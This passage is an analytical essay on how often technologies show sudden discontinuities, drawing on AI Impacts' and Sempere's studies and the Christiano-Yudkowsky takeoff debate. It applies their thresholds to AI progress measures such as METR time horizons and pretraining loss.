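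Sempere replied that eight cases are too few to settle much. If the true rate were 32%, the probability of finding exactly two jumps among eight would be 28%, and the probability of exactly three would be 27%. Sempere also compared the broad categories with the narrower ones. Big discontinuities occurred in 5 of the 21 broad categories and 7 of the 29 narrower ones, or 24% of each group. Medium discontinuities were more common in the broad categories.

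The researcher thought AI might be one of the broad categories, in which case the 43% could be about right. But 43% seems too high as a base rate, because it applies only to technologies that already looked like strong candidates. For a broad category chosen without that knowledge, the estimate is about 10% (43% of Sempere's 24%). The researcher also doubted that a jump somewhere in AI was the right thing to count, because a leap in diagnosing cancer would be much less worrying than a leap in predicting geopolitics.

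In 2021, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated with several others whether AI would advance gradually. Sempere objected that the 24% base rate was much higher than the 5% that kept coming up in their discussion. One participant replied that 24% was reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but that the debate was about a jump around the time AI reached roughly human-level intelligence. A 24% chance over the whole history of AI is easily compatible with a 5% chance at that point.

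The participant had other reasons for a lower number. People had worked on AI for sixty years, so they had probably already made the easy discoveries, and nobody could point to anything likely to cause a jump. The jump under debate was also far larger than most of Sempere's, as if the first bomb able to destroy a city could also have destroyed the Earth. Unlike the point about timing, these reasons depend on a view of how AI works.

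The participant also thought some of Sempere's 12 cases were weak. Petroleum use could soar whenever oil replaced an older fuel, even if people's ability to heat their homes or travel didn't suddenly improve. The modern type of transistor was at first slower and less reliable than its predecessor, and another commenter noted that computing power per dollar kept improving at about the same rate when the new type appeared. But the participant did count printing, which Grace had judged not robust. The 24% therefore depends on both the technologies in the sample and the measures people care about.

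### Opposite readings of the results

Before the 2020 report, AI Impacts had described jumps as very rare. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, refers to an "extremely low base rate for all technologies". An update in May 2020, a month after Grace's report, left that wording unchanged.

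Grace concluded that large discontinuities were more common than expected, "though still not that common". Grace had earlier thought that few existed because good examples were hard to find, but later suggestions and chance finds made that inference look weaker. The more systematic method also turned up many jumps that nobody would notice on a graph, though Grace was less sure how much those mattered.

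The old wording and the new findings conflict less than they appear to. An average trend has one large robust jump per thousand years, so the chance of one in the next year is very low. But the chance that a technology will ever have such a jump is hard to call extremely low, even if it is only 8%.

Some readers took away the opposite of Grace's conclusion. One remembered the report as finding almost no discontinuities, with nuclear weapons as a doubtful exception, and was surprised by how many it contained when they returned to it about two years later. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, credits Grace with "lots of great examples" of technologies that progressed smoothly and uses them to support Christiano's expectation of gradual progress in AI.

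Alexander claims only that technologies usually progress smoothly, and AI Impacts' results support that. Of the 38 trends it studied, 26 had no large robust discontinuity and 18 had no discontinuity worth even ten years of earlier progress, even though the researchers were looking for jumps. On average, 86% of a trend's progress came from something other than large robust discontinuities.

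## Applying the hundred-year threshold to AI

Two of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied were about AI, and neither contained a discontinuity of even ten years. One was the error rate in ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs. The neural network AlexNet was an important advance in 2012, but Grace put it only a few years ahead of the trend, which was based on two years of results. The other was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The rating rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend, in 2008, stands out on the graph.

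Grace thought two trends were too few to show whether AI differs from other technologies. Using an error rate can also limit the size of a measurable jump. If the error rate is 50% and falling by ten percentage points a year, the trend reaches zero in five years, so even a perfect program can be at most five years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts also tried the logarithm and the inverse of ImageNet's error rate, which have no such limit, and AlexNet was still less than ten years ahead.

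### How large a step a hundred years would be

AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress, so a jump must be larger to count when the trend is already growing quickly. A commenter on Sempere's study of 50 technologies imagined that the United States had secretly been running an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project for five years, at a cost of about $1 trillion, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. That would be a 10,000-fold rise in spending. But the computing power used to train AI was then growing so fast that the commenter put the jump at slightly under four years, too small for AI Impacts to count. If computing power had doubled only once every two years, the same rise would have been worth about 27 years.

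For any exponential trend, leaving aside the time since the last record, the step required is:

improvement needed = 2^(years ahead ÷ doubling time in years)

Explosives had doubled in power about once every 500 years, so a new explosive 15% more powerful than the last would have been a century ahead of the trend. A measure that doubles every seven months doubles about 171 times in a century, growing by a factor of about 4 × 10^51. In ten years, the minimum for a moderate discontinuity, it doubles about 17 times, growing by a factor of roughly 145,000. The first nuclear weapons added about eleven doublings to the power of explosives. On a seven-month trend, that would be about six and a half years of progress, too little for AI Impacts to count as even a moderate discontinuity.

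METR, an organisation that tests AI models, initially reported that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is the time a human expert needs. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with more tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was still about seven months, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

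| Doubling time | Improvement worth 10 years | Improvement worth 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 145,000-fold | about 4 × 10^51 |
| 131 days | about 250 million-fold | about 10^84 |
| 89 days | more than 2 trillion-fold | about 10^124 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest time horizon in METR's January update, at 5 hours and 20 minutes. Even at the slowest of these rates, a model ten years ahead of Opus 4.5 would have to complete tasks that take a person about 770,000 hours, or nearly four centuries of full-time work.

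METR could not have measured such a jump. In May 2026 it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. That is only three times Opus 4.5's horizon, and a threefold increase is less than a year of progress at any of the three rates. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

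Errors in the time horizons matter much less for the threshold. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling times moved by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. A systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That equals three to nine months of progress, which is enough to obscure a small jump but not to create a ten-year discontinuity.

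A jump far below the threshold could still have large effects. With a doubling time of 89 days, one year's progress lengthens the time horizon about 17-fold, from just over five hours to more than two working weeks. The hundred-year threshold identifies extraordinary departures in technologies that improve slowly. On a trend this fast, progress could leave people very little time to adapt even without a large discontinuity.

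### Smooth progress on a measure nobody was watching

Another commenter on Sempere's study thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress almost useless for judging the risks of AI. The commenter argued that researchers with enough archives and hindsight can make almost any development look continuous. Coronavirus cases also follow a smooth curve. The commenter preferred to ask whether a change was too abrupt for other large groups to respond to, and whether progress in shipbuilding would have looked continuous to the Aztecs.

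Sempere replied that the study had not smoothed jumps away in this way. Radar improved through several versions during the Second World War, but Sempere counted it as a big discontinuity because progress was so fast, and noted that it made German submarines much less effective. This answers the criticism of Sempere's own judgements, but does not solve the wider problem of choosing a measure before anyone knows which one will matter.

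Yudkowsky raised the same problem in the debate with Christiano. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander illustrates it with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Researchers publish a paper in a minor journal the year it rises from 5 to 15, and the AI transforms society the year it rises from 66 to 200. AI Impacts' formula gives a discontinuity of zero in both years, because the growth rate is constant.

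Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued the existing trend on a perplexity benchmark. Another replied that nobody could have used that trend to predict when a model would become useful. Yudkowsky made much the same point in November 2026, after OpenAI published the perplexity of its models. He said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity level (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

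Christiano responded by asking for a better measure. If Yudkowsky thought perplexity was unimportant, Christiano was willing to predict gradual progress in revenue, in the jobs AI does or in any benchmark then in use. Yudkowsky doubted that such measures would give much warning, partly because regulation could keep useful AI off the market until much more dangerous systems existed.

Christiano also expected smooth progress on measures that people care about. AI companies try to make their systems useful and will already have made most of the easy improvements, he argued, so usefulness should rise steadily even if abilities that nobody is working on appear suddenly. Yudkowsky had argued that human abilities appeared suddenly in evolution, since chimpanzees have nothing close to human technology. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for making technology, so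 a small change could produce a large gain in that ability.

AI Impacts' data offer a rough test of this idea. The researchers separated features, which are desirable but not a product's main purpose, from performance measures, which come close to that purpose. A ship's size is a feature, while the amount of cotton a person can clean in a day is a performance measure. The table includes large discontinuities that Grace did not judge robust.

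| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a large discontinuity | Large discontinuities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 11 | 32 |
| Technical features | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 4 |

The contrast between product features and product performance is hard to explain by chance. If the six performance trends were independent and each had been as likely to jump as a product feature, the probability that none would jump would be about one in a thousand.

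However, the count of zero depends on a judgement about poor data. AI Impacts left out the apparent jumps in cotton cleaned per person per day, one of the performance measures, from two obscure gins that came before Whitney's. Grace also warned that people may be better at spotting jumps in some kinds of trend than in others, which would affect the cases they suggested.

The categories are also only a proxy for effort, because people sometimes work hard to improve a feature. Shipping companies, for example, had competed for decades to cross the Atlantic fastest before an aeroplane quadrupled the record speed. Grace left open whether trends jump less often when people work directly on improving them. The data partly support Christiano, and suggest that jumps in perplexity or a narrow skill would be less surprising than jumps in the overall usefulness of AI.

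### Jumps that come from spending

Yudkowsky's examples of sudden progress included AlphaGo, a Go program that was far better than its predecessors. Christiano replied that too few people had been interested in AI to fill in the gaps between earlier programs and AlphaGo. He expected far fewer such jumps if investment reached trillions of dollars, because many competing groups would try each small improvement as soon as it became worthwhile.

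A sudden increase in one group's spending could have the opposite effect. Sempere's commenters disagreed about whether to count the result as a discontinuity. One argued that a model which improves as predicted when its developers spend more is different from a technological breakthrough. Forecasters can study budgets directly, and this commenter thought a sudden leap in AI investment was unlikely in the near future. Another thought that only the size and timing of the improvement mattered, not its cause.

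AI Impacts counts nuclear weapons as a discontinuity even though the Manhattan Project presumably spent far more than earlier research on explosives. That makes sense if the aim is to record how often people would have been wrong to extrapolate a trend. For a forecast about AI, the cause matters more, because a jump that requires a huge new budget is less likely when nobody can raise the money.

Large increases in scale had not produced such a jump by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought that bigger training runs might bring very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August. Several training runs were much bigger than GPT-4's, but progress was somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

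### Faster growth without a discontinuity

A trend can also speed up for good. Grace saw a sharp change in the growth rate of 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If the relationship is real, a discontinuity is a sign that more fast progress may follow. Grace based this finding on a quick look at the data and thought someone should check it before relying on it.

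The way AI Impacts measures jumps may explain some of the overlap. It compares a new record with the old rate of progress, so the first record after a speed-up will be ahead of the trend even if there was no separate jump:

years ahead = (new rate ÷ old rate − 1) × years since the last record

If progress doubles in speed, a record set 20 years later will be 20 years ahead of the old trend, but one set three months later will be only three months ahead. When records are frequent, progress can therefore speed up enormously without any single record being far ahead of the trend. Growth in the land speed record went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year, about ninety times as fast, but the new records came so close together that none was as much as ten years ahead of a single straight line.

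AI developers release models every few months, so AI progress could speed up greatly without any single release being a discontinuity. Some evidence from 2026 fits this pattern. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on the company's own code. Pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

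Nine months at the new rate equal about 5.3 years of progress at the old rate, or 4.6 after subtracting the nine months that passed. Even treated as a single jump, the change is below the ten-year minimum. Getting ten years ahead would take about 20 months at the new rate, with no new record in between, and getting a hundred years ahead would take more than 16 years. AI Impacts would more likely treat this as a change in growth rate.

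The old rate may also have been unusually slow. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining results barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research and spare computing power at once. In that case, part of the rapid improvement was delayed progress. The shape of the graph could also be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

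Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Tracking only the loss can therefore miss large improvements. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

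*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four broader measures of capability. Epoch AI fitted several curves to each record and compared how well they predicted data held back from the fit. This method is more formal than Grace's personal judgement of what is robust, but it tests for faster growth, not for a jump of a given size.

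*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic found progress since October 2025 to be about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A year at double speed puts the company one year ahead of its old trend. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), also on LessWrong, notes that OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024 and suggests that Anthropic may simply have reached the same stage later.

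Part of Anthropic's gain may have come as a single jump when it introduced Mythos, a family of larger models. dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) agreed with METR that a jump alone could not explain Anthropic's general capability scores, but found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fitted them quite well. With so few models, it is hard to tell a jump from the start of faster growth.

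### Scores that rank models without measuring distance

All these calculations assume that equal steps on a measure represent equal amounts of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability meets this condition. A one-point rise on a benchmark may not always represent the same improvement in ability, whereas a rise of one degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better, so claims about a "big leap" have no fixed unit.

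Time horizons have the same problem, even though minutes are a familiar unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so AI Impacts' formula would treat each as about 23 months of progress on a trend that doubles every seven months.

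Researchers can avoid this assumption by waiting to see how long another system takes to catch up, as Sempere did with the length of the *Great Eastern*. This requires only a ranking, but the answer comes too late to be a warning. It also makes a jump look smaller if progress speeds up afterwards, since competitors then catch up sooner.
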